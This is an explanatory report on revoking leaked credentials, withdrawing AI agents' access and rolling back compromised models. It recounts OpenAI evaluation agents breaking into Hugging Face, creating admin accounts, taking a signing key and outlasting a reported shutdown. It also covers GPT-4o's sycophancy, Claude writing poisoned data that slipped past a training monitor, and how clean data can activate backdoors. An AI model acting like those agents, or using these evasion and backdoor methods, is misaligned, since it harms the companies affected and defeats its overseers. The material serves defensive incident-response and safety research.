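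Blocking only some of a key's actions makes more sense for a cloud key than for a key to an AI model. A cloud key may keep a company's website running, and Amazon can block the most dangerous actions without disrupting the website. An ordinary AI API key mostly just lets its holder send requests to a model at the owner's expense, so there is little left to preserve once the issuer blocks those requests.

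Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) measured how quickly Amazon applies its restriction. Codatus, a startup building a product to warn teams when their GitHub settings change, put a working AWS key in each of 75 private code repositories. It made each repository public for one of five periods between 60 seconds and 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period, and logged every use of the keys.

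The first outsider used a key six minutes after its repository became public, and most keys were first used at around eight minutes. Amazon imposed its restriction 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure, which gave the fastest outsider more than four hours to use the key before then.

Outsiders used the keys 139 times:

- One operation with two network addresses made 126 of the requests, all of them checks that a key still worked. It tried keys from 32 repositories.
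- A scanner running TruffleHog checked one key in each of eight repositories.
- One machine made five requests that went further, listing computers and databases in the account. It used keys from two repositories.

Thirty-eight of the 139 uses came after Codatus had made the repository private again. No outsider used a key from the repositories that were public for only 60 seconds, but Amazon restricted those keys too because GitHub had reported them.

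It is unclear why the restriction took so long. Codatus says GitHub's scan began as soon as a repository became public. The CyberWire's guest had seen AWS test a newly published key almost instantly and send an urgent email, but did not say when any restriction followed. That key was in newly published code, whereas Codatus made existing private repositories public, and GitHub or Amazon may handle the two cases differently. An owner who leaks an AWS key can't rely on Amazon to restrict it before someone else tries it.

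The restriction can also become permanent if the owner never switches off the key. In August 2026, Truffle Security reported on leaked AWS keys collected from public sources. According to MIND, a security vendor, Amazon had already applied its quarantine policy to 929 of the users behind those keys, but their keys still worked.

Many of these accounts were probably abandoned experiments. The median account spent three cents in July, according to Truffle Security (2026), but nine spent more than $10,000 each.

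Quarantine also fails for root keys, which belong to the user with full control over an entire account. Amazon attaches the quarantine policy to a user, but its system does not allow such policies on the root user. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that 526 of the keys in the study were root keys. Amazon would need another way to restrict them.

### What automatic revocation can't see

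Issuers can act only on leaks they know about. GitHub forwards keys from public code, and KeyDrop finds keys on public web pages. Neither system detects keys that an intruder copies from a developer's build pipeline and keeps private. Thieves also trade keys in private chats and forums. Aurora Johnson, a volunteer at KeyDrop, says many security researchers monitor these places, but they can report only what they see.

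Keys also leak in places that get less attention than GitHub. According to MIND, the largest source of exposed keys in Truffle Security's August study was Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. AI developers use it heavily, so scanning only their GitHub accounts could miss many leaks.

A scanner also needs to recognise the credential and identify its issuer. Many API keys begin with letters that identify the service, but an ordinary password looks like any other text. A database password may also work only on a company's own server, with no outside issuer to revoke it. These generic credentials make up more than half of the leaked secrets GitGuardian detects, according to Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*. GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* puts private keys in a similar category and warns that searches for them produce more false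 alarms.

Finally, an issuer that revokes a key automatically may not look for sessions or credentials that a thief has already created with it, so the owner still has to check for them. An email saying that the issuer has disabled a key is a good reason to investigate.

After a private break-in, the developer can at least report the stolen keys to their issuers itself, but only if it knows which keys the intruder took. OpenAI's form and GitHub's revocation tools accept such reports, and an issuer can revoke a key even when the employee who discovers the theft lacks permission to do so.

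## Withdrawing an AI agent's access

An agent's access is often harder to revoke than an API key because it is spread across several companies. The agent collects access tokens as it works and may leave jobs running on other people's servers. Researchers have designed ways to trace and end this access, but have tested them only in controlled experiments.

### One agent's chain of access

An agent's access usually begins when a user or company grants it permission to act on their behalf within certain limits. The agent uses this grant to get tokens for the tools it needs. It may pass narrower tokens to other agents, called sub-agents, that do part of the task, and it may schedule jobs at outside companies. These links form a delegation chain.

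Suppose Dana, an engineer at an AI developer, asks an agent to test a model every night and email the results to a customer on Friday. (The example is invented.) The agent builds up its access in stages:

1. Dana approves a grant in her company's login system. It lasts a month.
2. The agent uses the grant to get a token for the company's file storage. The token lasts an hour, and the agent renews it when necessary.
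3. The agent gives a sub-agent a narrower version of the token, which can read only one folder, so that it can draw charts.
4. The agent sets up the nightly test at a cloud company, which gives the job its own credential.
5. The agent hands Friday's email to a mail service, which accepts it for later delivery.

At noon on Tuesday, Dana's company suspects that someone has taken control of the agent, and revokes the grant.

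| What the agent set up | What happens after noon | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal of the storage token | The login system refuses it | Revoking the grant |
| Storage token issued at 11:40 | It may work until 12:40 | The storage service refuses the token |
| The sub-agent's narrower token | It may work until 12:40 | The storage service refuses this token too |
| The nightly test | It runs at 2 a.m. with its own credential | The cloud company deletes the job and revokes its credential |
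| Friday's email | The mail service sends it | Someone cancels the email |

The only certain effect of revoking the grant is to stop the renewals. The two storage tokens would also stop working at noon if the storage service checked every request with the login system, but many services validate tokens themselves. The cloud company and the mail service have no reason to check Dana's grant again.

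The company may also struggle to reconstruct this list. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, services often log an agent's actions as if the user had carried them out, so the storage log might show only Dana's name. The paper recommends tokens that identify both the user and the agent, which would also let a service refuse the agent without locking out Dana.

A responder can overlook credentials held by an agent's tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. MCP covers how the agent identifies itself to the server that provides a tool. When the paper appeared in October 2025, MCP did not yet fully standardise how that server logs in to the service behind it, such as GitHub. The server may therefore hold a separate GitHub credential, which would remain in place if the responder revoked only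 the agent's token.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* also recommends deleting a compromised agent's identity from every connected system, because revoking only its credentials may leave the identity registered and on access lists. This seems to conflict with *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which advises keeping retired identities to preserve the record of their actions. A company can probably follow both recommendations by removing the identity from every access list and keeping the logs.

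### Signs that an agent has stopped

After ordering an agent to stop, a responder may see the agent's software acknowledge the cancellation, its process end, and the issuer confirm that it has revoked the token. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (September 2026), Zhu and Wang argue that even together, these signs do not prove that the agent's authority is gone.

A cancel message is only a request. Under both MCP and A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, a service can acknowledge a cancellation while some of the work continues. When a process ends, the responder knows only that one program has stopped on one machine, and tasks elsewhere may still be running. Revoking the token, as with any credential, does not end access derived from it.

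*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks and found that actions could still take effect after a stop was reported.

Zhu and Wang illustrate the problem with a worker agent that serves two grants, A and B. Under grant A, the worker has a queued message and a reservation with an outside provider, perhaps for computing time. The responder cancels A's task, revokes the grant's token and sees the original process end. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a purchase.

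Deleting the worker would prevent the purchase, but would also stop its legitimate work under grant B. If the worker is left alone, it might use grant B's authority to finish the task from grant A. The responder needs to end everything that depends on grant A while letting the work that grant B independently permits continue.

### A cut, then a block at every service

Zhu and Wang's method separates the decision to withdraw a grant from its enforcement:

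1. **Cut.** The system that issued the grant permanently retires it and refuses to create or extend any access under it. It also fixes the list of services and messages that the responder will have to check.
2. **Trace.** Each service identifies the tokens, jobs, messages and reservations that rely on the retired grant.
3. **Block.** Each service that can carry out an action starts refusing requests made under the grant. It issues a signed receipt for any relevant request that it accepted before the block.
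4. **Match.** The responder checks that every message sent between services under the grant was accepted, refused or allowed to expire.
5. **Combine.** A separate program checks the services' signed reports and decides whether the withdrawal is complete.

In Dana's case, revoking the grant at noon withdrew the agent's permission, but her company would still need to block access at the storage service, the cloud company and the mail service.

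Messages need a separate check because services' reports can each be accurate but together wrongly suggest that no messages remain. For example, one service may report that it has nothing left to send, and then send a message. If the receiving service reports an empty inbox just before the message arrives, neither report will include the message, which can still start a job.

The method has three possible outcomes:

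- **Finished:** every service on the list has installed its block, and the responder can account for all the work and messages that depended on the grant.
- **Not finished:** someone has found a token, job or message that can still act.
- **Cannot tell:** some evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because a service did not reply.

A responder must never treat a timeout as proof that an agent's work has finished. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service can neither list an agent's work nor block it, no amount of evidence from other services can reliably settle whether that work has finished. Many outside services probably fall into this group today, because an ordinary MCP or A2A cancellation does not supply the evidence that Zhu and Wang's method needs.

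Even after the program declares a withdrawal "finished", the agent's earlier actions may not have been undone, and the agent may still have access under other grants. The program could also declare the withdrawal finished too early if the list of services is incomplete, because a service that nobody knew about can't return "cannot tell". Aqua, Cloudflare and Grafana had the same inventory problem with ordinary credentials.

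Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 prepared cases. In the main comparison, an action was already scheduled when the responder intervened:

| What the responder did | Cases | Did the late action take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a cancel message | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Made the cut, with no block | 1 | Yes |
| Made the cut and installed the block | 2 | No |
| The same, after a restart or with an outdated process | 2 | No |

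The remaining cases tested other rules, such as how the program handles missing evidence. All 17 gave the expected result. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

The tests ran locally, contacted no outside service, and represented the agent's actions as harmless entries in a file. They show that the software follows its own rules, but they can't show how often a real withdrawal would succeed or how many companies would agree to install the blocks.

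### An order that a service stores but does not enforce

Even a service that accepts a revocation may fail to apply it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a test system with eight gateways, the servers that decide whether an agent may use a tool. A login server sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver was supposed to pass it to four gateways.

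The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and saved each revocation, so the login server recorded it as delivered. The gateways never received the revocations and kept allowing calls.

In every round of the test, 112 of 225 calls (about 50%) took effect after the revocation. The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the disconnected gateways, so this share is not a failure rate. When they restored the connection, the gateways refused every call. The delay with Google's API keys ends by itself, but a disconnected gateway could go on accepting a token until someone repairs the connection or the token expires.

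The same researchers tested a live agent on ten tasks involving files and databases, running each task twice under each condition. When revocation worked normally, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. When one receiver failed to pass on the revocation order, the agent made 344 further calls, which changed files or databases 145 times.

The agent seems to have mostly given up after a refusal, which would explain the large difference in the number of calls. But the researchers used a single small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and only 4 of the 60 runs completed their task. A more capable agent might be more persistent.

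The researchers conclude that a withdrawal is complete only when every gateway confirms that it is refusing the agent and a separate check finds no forbidden actions over a set period. They compared this rule with two simpler ones on eight prepared cases, only one of which was a complete withdrawal. The first accepted the receivers' confirmation that they had saved the withdrawal order, and it wrongly counted the other seven cases as complete. The second waited for every gateway to confirm that it was refusing the agent, and it was still wrong in five. In three of those five, a forbidden action had gone through, which a gateway's confirmation can't undo.

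### Tokens that agents pass on offline

An agent can give a sub-agent limited access in two main ways. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes both.

With token exchange, the agent asks the issuer for a narrower token on the sub-agent's behalf. The issuer can record every token in the chain and revoke any of them, but each delegation requires an extra request, which slows down systems where agents delegate often.

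With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, an agent can narrow its token without contacting the issuer. It might add the restriction "read this folder only" and pass the token to a sub-agent, which can add more restrictions but can't remove the existing ones. This works well for agents at different companies, but the issuer may not know how many narrower tokens exist or who holds them.

If Dana revokes the first agent's access, there is "no clear, immediate mechanism" for passing that decision down a chain of such tokens, according to the paper. In both formats, a narrowed token still carries an identifier from the original, so a service that has been notified of the revocation can refuse every token derived from it. The issuer therefore has to notify every service that might accept one, which is somewhat easier than finding every copy.

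The paper identifies two standards that could help. The Shared Signals Framework lets companies send each other security events, including revocations, in close to real time. OpenID Provider Commands lets a login provider instruct another service to end a user's session. Both work only if the receiving service supports the standard and acts on the message. Until support is widespread, limiting how long a token lasts or how many actions it allows can reduce the damage.

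### Agents with a second source of authority

Responders can also revoke too much. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent each authorise the same specialist agent, which passes some of its work to an assistant. If the company withdraws the scheduling agent's authorisation, a simple system would cut off the specialist and everything below it. The specialist's work for the billing agent would stop too, although nobody meant to withdraw the billing agent's authorisation.

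Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking the link between two agents instead of the agent at the end of it. Their system draws all the authorisations as a graph and calculates:

agents that lose access = agents reachable before removing the link − agents reachable after removing it.

An agent is reachable if an unbroken chain of authorisations connects it to a trusted starting point, such as a user. Without the scheduling link, the specialist and its assistant are still reachable through billing, so both keep their access.

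The same calculation also prevents the opposite mistake of leaving access in place. If the assistant belonged to another company and depended entirely on the withdrawn link, it should lose its access, but a system that revokes only agents inside its own company would let the assistant keep it.

The order of the calculation matters during an incident, when a responder may withdraw many links at once. Suppose the company withdraws both the scheduling and the billing links. Removing either one alone would cut off nobody, because the other would remain. Software that calculated the effect of each removal separately and combined the results would therefore revoke nothing, even though the specialist has lost both sources of authority. In randomly generated graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches tested.

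Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 500 runs of workflows they built with LangGraph, a popular agent framework. In all 320 withdrawals where an agent had a second source of authority, VERA preserved the agent's access and the simple system revoked it. In another 880 cases, the withdrawal should have affected an agent at a different organisation, and a system limited to one organisation missed at least one such agent every time.

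The perfect scores mainly show that the software works and that the alternatives fail in predictable ways, because the researchers defined the correct answer as the one VERA calculates. The workflows were also controlled examples. Shared agents may still be common in practice, since 31 of 47 program graphs from public LangGraph applications contained a component with more than one incoming link. Those graphs show how work moves through a program, but not who authorised it.

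VERA seems fast enough to use in an emergency. For a graph of 2,000 agents, it took about 2 milliseconds to work out which agents should lose access and about half a second to verify the signed proof.

But VERA is designed to withdraw an authorisation, and a break-in often needs a broader response. If an intruder controls the specialist agent, the billing agent's permission is no reason to keep it running. Liu and colleagues accept that it is appropriate to revoke everything an agent holds when someone has compromised its key. Early in an incident, a responder may not know whether the problem is the scheduling agent or the specialist, so it is probably safer to suspend both and restore the billing work once someone has checked the specialist.

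VERA also assumes that one valid source of authority is enough. If company policy requires both scheduling and billing to approve the specialist's work, withdrawing either approval should stop it.

Zhu and Wang's method can handle both policies and is stricter about unfinished work. In VERA, the specialist keeps its access through the remaining link. Zhu and Wang's rules let a task that began under the withdrawn grant continue only if the system explicitly authorises that task again under the other grant. This prevents an intruder's unfinished tasks from continuing under someone else's permission.

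### The Drift tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. To do its job, it held tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, including the sales software Salesforce. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many of those accounts.

On August 20, Drift's owner, Salesloft, worked with Salesforce to revoke all the active tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which investigated the thefts, reported that the thieves were active in Salesforce from August 8 to at least August 18. It estimated that the campaign might have affected more than 700 organisations.

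The August 20 revocation cut the risky connection for hundreds of customers at about the same time, without each having to revoke its own Salesforce tokens. But it covered only Salesforce. On August 28, Google said the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection. Google then revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. The thieves had also searched the copied data for passwords and cloud keys, which revoking Drift's tokens did not disable.

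### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal security evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI had not intended. The incident is unusually useful because both companies described their responses, and because an AI developer was itself running the agents that broke in.

The main events of the response, taken mostly from OpenAI's technical report, were:

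| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the evaluation. On-call staff advise that it does not need to stop. |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| July 7 | The security evaluations resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
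| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has revoked the affected credentials. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and begins containment. |
| July 23 | OpenAI's teams report that they have shut down all work using the research model's family. |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds another version from the same family and shuts it down. |

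Besides revoking credentials on July 5, OpenAI rebuilt the server without the credential that its research jobs had shared and blocked the weaknesses it had found, but the agents found another way out within three days. Revoking a credential removes only the access that depends on it, and these agents could still look for new weaknesses. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating with each other. Keeping the evaluations off until someone understood this would probably have been more effective than revoking more credentials.

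Hugging Face responded without knowing who was running the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week". The company closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens.

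Hugging Face used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out which credentials the agents had touched. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models initially blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also avoided sending the exposed credentials to another company.

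According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its systems before its team and OpenAI's made contact. A service can therefore block an agent without help from the company running the agent, but this protects only that service. Agents were still active inside OpenAI on July 19, several days after Hugging Face had stopped them on its own systems.

OpenAI was slow to realise that its own models were involved. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, which helped both companies realise they were investigating the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI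 accidental attack*, writes that Hugging Face said the credentials were already revoked, but OpenAI confirms this for only two.

The clean-up inside OpenAI shows how much access agents can create for themselves. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also shut down six groups of programs that the models had started, and they disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages. Revoking only the agents' original credentials would have left all of this in place.

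The agents had also obtained a key that the internal server used to sign administrator tokens. Anyone with such a key can make new tokens, so revoking the existing ones achieves little until the owner replaces the key or shuts down the server. OpenAI eventually removed the server from that research environment. It also stopped the evaluation from running and began rebuilding the affected systems.

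Some of the access was outside both companies' control. OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, using credentials that other people had exposed publicly. OpenAI could notify the services but could not revoke those credentials itself.

The public accounts give more detail about what the companies revoked than about how they confirmed that the revocation had worked. OpenAI's description of its initial response lists the accounts, programs and systems that staff removed, but neither it nor Hugging Face's disclosure mentions a test of the old credentials. Rebuilding the affected machines gives some extra assurance because it can remove accounts and programs that nobody has found, but it can't disable a credential that an agent has copied elsewhere.

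OpenAI's later discovery suggests that its list of running models was incomplete. On July 28, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The next day, it shut down a version from the same family that had little traffic, which probably made it easier to miss. This version may not have been the model in the announcement, so the two statements do not necessarily conflict. But it had still been running after a shutdown that OpenAI's teams had reported as complete six days earlier.

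## Rolling back a deployed model

In July 2026, OpenAI could switch off its research model without replacing it, but a model that customers depend on needs a trusted replacement. OpenAI returned ChatGPT's users to an earlier version in about a day in April 2025, but the version it withdrew was faulty, not malicious. After an attack, the developer would first have to work out which versions the intruder had not tampered with.

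### From the bad version to the old one

Rolling back a hosted model takes five steps:

1. Choose a known-good version.
2. Load it onto the servers and send users' requests to it, usually a portion at a time in case the old version causes problems of its own.
3. Move the customers whose programs ask for the bad version by name.
4. Have partner companies withdraw the copies they run on their own clouds.
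5. Check which version is answering.

The third step is necessary because customers can request a model by a moving name or a fixed one. "Chat-latest" is a moving name for the latest model available to ChatGPT's paying users, and OpenAI updated it on October 7, 2026. OpenAI can roll back customers who use that name just by pointing it at an older version. Other customers choose a dated version so that their programs don't change behaviour unexpectedly, and any program set to the bad version will keep requesting it.

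The developer can refuse these requests or answer them with the known-good version. When OpenAI retires a dated version, requests for it return an error, according to the consultancy Private DevOps. An error stops the customer's program, while a substitute keeps it running on a version the customer may never have tested it with. Substituting is probably better for a chat feature, and refusing is probably better for a program that makes medical or financial decisions without supervision.

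The normal retirement process is too slow for an emergency. After OpenAI marks a model as "deprecated", customers can keep using it until the announced shutdown date. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* lists notice periods of two weeks for some preview models and at least three months for certain other types, but says OpenAI can shorten them for safety or compliance reasons.

Some customers have also fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Model retirements*, a page of Microsoft's documentation, lists a different retirement schedule for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A fine-tuned copy of a bad version may inherit its faults. If it does, and the customer has no earlier copy to return to, they have to repeat the fine-tuning on the known-good version.

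Cloud partners such as Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, also set their own retirement dates. The planned retirement of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, shows how many separate shutdowns one model can need. The dates come from OpenAI's *Model retirements* (2026), OpenAI's community forum and *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

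| Where customers used GPT-4o | Planned end |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | February 13, 2026 |
| Azure, May 2024 version, standard deployments | March 31, 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, May 2024 version | October 23, 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, further shutdown listed on the forum | January 14, 2027 |

The May 2024 version was due to leave Azure's standard service almost seven months before it left OpenAI's own API. Neither retirement was urgent, so the gap is weak evidence of how fast the two companies could act together, but it does show that removing a model from ChatGPT leaves it running elsewhere. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes another exception, under which some organisations can keep selected older models for a limited time.

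For the final check, each server can report a hash of the model file it has loaded, a short string calculated from the file that in practice changes whenever the file does. Testers can also send requests from outside, but they need many. Suppose 2% of servers still run the bad version, every reply correctly identifies its version, and each request goes to a random server. A tester needs 149 requests for a 95% chance of finding the bad version (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95). Real services don't route requests at random, so testers should send them from several regions, as Leon did with Google's deleted keys.

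### OpenAI's April 2025 rollback

The update that OpenAI withdrew had made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, and it also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before release | Some expert testers say the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Other tests look good, and OpenAI goes ahead. |
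| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update. |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete. |
| Sunday, April 27 | The problem is clear. Late that night, OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins a full rollback. |
| About Tuesday, April 29 | The rollback is complete, after around 24 hours. |

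The bad version was in use for about five days, and the rollback took only the last day. OpenAI says it needed those 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A developer willing to accept an outage could presumably have stopped the bad version much sooner.

OpenAI could make a quick fix on Sunday night because it knew the model was flattering users and could write instructions against that. Writing instructions against a hidden behaviour that nobody had seen yet would be much harder.

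The warnings before the release are also relevant to an attack. OpenAI gave the testers' unease less weight than the reaction of a small group of users who had tried the update and seemed to like it. None of its required pre-release tests checked for sycophancy. An intruder who altered a model would presumably try to make it pass the developer's usual tests, and users might well enjoy talking to the altered model.

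In other ways the case was easy. OpenAI knew that its own update had caused the trouble, so it could restore the previous version without checking it for tampering, and no intruder was trying to interfere with the switch. The rollback is therefore good evidence of how fast OpenAI could move in 2025, but not of how well a rollback would work against an attacker.

The July 2026 shutdown was closer to a response to an attack, but OpenAI did not describe returning to an earlier version. Trivy's locked releases gave users a safe version to return to after a break-in, but Trivy is ordinary software, not a model.

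### When users demand a version back

Customers can also push a developer to bring back a version that it has withdrawn. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). When a ChatGPT account received GPT-5, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from it. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI provided no transition period and that old GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5.

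Many users complained. OpenAI changed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. On August 12, GPT-4o returned to the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Users on the free plan did not get GPT-4o back, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

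OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in 2026, announcing on January 29 that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI did not reverse the decision this time, though some users were still campaigning against it in October. According to 量子位, one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights. Publishing them would satisfy the campaigners, but OpenAI could then never fully withdraw the model.

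OpenAI could safely restore GPT-4o when users demanded it in August 2025, because nothing suggested that the model was dangerous. It would have to refuse if an intruder had altered the model. Many users would probably accept that explanation, but some might not, because a model with a hidden fault can seem normal in everyday use. A developer can reduce the pressure to restore a compromised model by keeping a second trusted model with a similar style available.

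### Choosing a version after tampering

After a break-in, the previous version of the model may also be compromised. The developer has to find the earliest date when the intruder could have changed the training data, the training code or the weights, and then look for a version that was finished before then.

Suppose an intruder gained the power to edit a developer's training data on March 10, and the developer found out on June 1. (The example is invented.) The developer has four versions:

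| Version | Weights finished | Released | Training data | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | February 1 | February 20 | Collected before the break-in | Yes, if the file is unchanged |
| B | March 5 | March 25 | Collected before the break-in | Yes, if the file is unchanged |
| C | April 20 | May 2 | Includes data that the intruder could edit | No |
| D | May 15 | May 28 | From a separate store, plus examples written by C | No |

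Version B is the best choice because it is the newest version with no known link to the intruder. A team that went by release dates would reject B because it came out after the break-in, while a team that checked only where the intruder had been would miss D's connection to C and accept D.

The choice depends heavily on the March 10 date. If new evidence showed that the intruder had arrived on March 1, B would no longer be safe. Rolling back further reduces this risk, but an older model is usually less capable and may lack later safety fixes.

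A developer can use signed records to check whether a file has changed. When training ends, it calculates a hash of the weights and signs it with a private key. Before a rollback, it calculates the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It can do the same for each batch of training data, and record which batches and earlier models went into each version. Without those records, nobody could tell that D had learned from C.

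A valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since someone signed it. If the data were already bad, the developer will have signed a bad model. An intruder who controls the signing system can also get a malicious file signed, as when LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious release of October 2026. The developer therefore needs to keep the records and the signing key where the training systems can't reach them.

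Links like the one between C and D are probably common at AI developers. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data for later ones, write research code, monitor AI agents and assess the alignment of newly trained models. A compromised version could therefore have written training examples for its successor and helped to approve that successor. The developer should then repeat any safety assessment that relied on the compromised version.

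Reading the training examples may not reveal that one model has passed a behavior to another. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but under some conditions a second model trained on them began to answer in German. This transfer depends on both models having the same starting point, and a developer's successive versions may well share one.

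### Why repair may not replace a rollback

An old version may be months behind the current one, so the developer has good reason to try repairing the compromised version instead. It could remove suspicious training data and retrain the model, or dilute the bad data with good data. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that either approach can leave the problem in place.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the screening of training data at Anthropic. They asked Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction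 and role-play.

The test was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. Outside attackers usually can't practise against a developer's monitor, but an intruder who has reached the training systems might be able to copy it. After a break-in, a clean result from that monitor would therefore be weak evidence.

Clarke and colleagues studied how dilution with clean data affects backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier studies had mostly found that clean data weakened a backdoor, left it unchanged or tied it more closely to its trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also switch a backdoor on.

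In their main experiment, the German-speaking model wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists, and the copy never answered in German. They then repeated the training with the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

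Extra training does not explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using 20 times as many of them produced at most 4%. With 100,000 clean lists added, about 500 poisoned ones were enough for the model to start learning the backdoor.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that training can link German to either the number task or the name Michael, because the two always appear together in the poisoned data. On their account, training favours the task because it is more prominent, so no German appears in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve the task. The clean data contain the same task without German, so only the name can account for the difference.

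They express the idea in a simple formula for the share of the hidden trait that appears when someone uses the trigger:

share = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, while *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the formula gives about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples added, it gives 76%, close to the 72% in the experiment. With unrelated clean data (*q* = 0), it stays at 3%.

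The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. The researchers used examples in which an assistant cheats on a task, each with a prompt telling it to care only about passing the grading script. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 4.3% of the time before training. Training on the cheating examples alone raised this to a peak of 6.7%. When the data was 20% cheating examples and 80% normal answers, the rate peaked at 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt it was only 4.5%, so a developer who tested the model in the usual way would have seen almost no effect.

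Training a small model on a suspicious batch of data may not reveal whether the batch is safe, because it could look harmless alone and still create a backdoor as part of the full training set. OpenAI had a loosely similar experience with its GPT-4o update. It believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together made the model sycophantic.

Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models and mixed the clean and poisoned data in the same training run. They did not train an already compromised model further on clean data, as a developer attempting a repair might. But they cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues that did test further training on helpful and harmless data. This training suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the misalignment came back when prompts resembled the original bad training.

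There is evidence on the other side. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) ranked training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to misalignment. In several model families, removing the most influential 20% left a less misaligned model than removing the least influential 20%. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents devised further training to mitigate ten alignment failures, and the early results were encouraging. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks.

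Both methods work only if someone can measure the failure. A developer that knows what the intruder taught the model may be able to repair it, but one that doesn't know can't test whether a repair worked. Harabor, Ye and colleagues ran into this problem in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), when they tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adjusting internal activity while the models ran. Adjustments based on general questions did no better than random ones. Adjustments based on the trigger worked better, but the user of a compromised model would not normally know the trigger.

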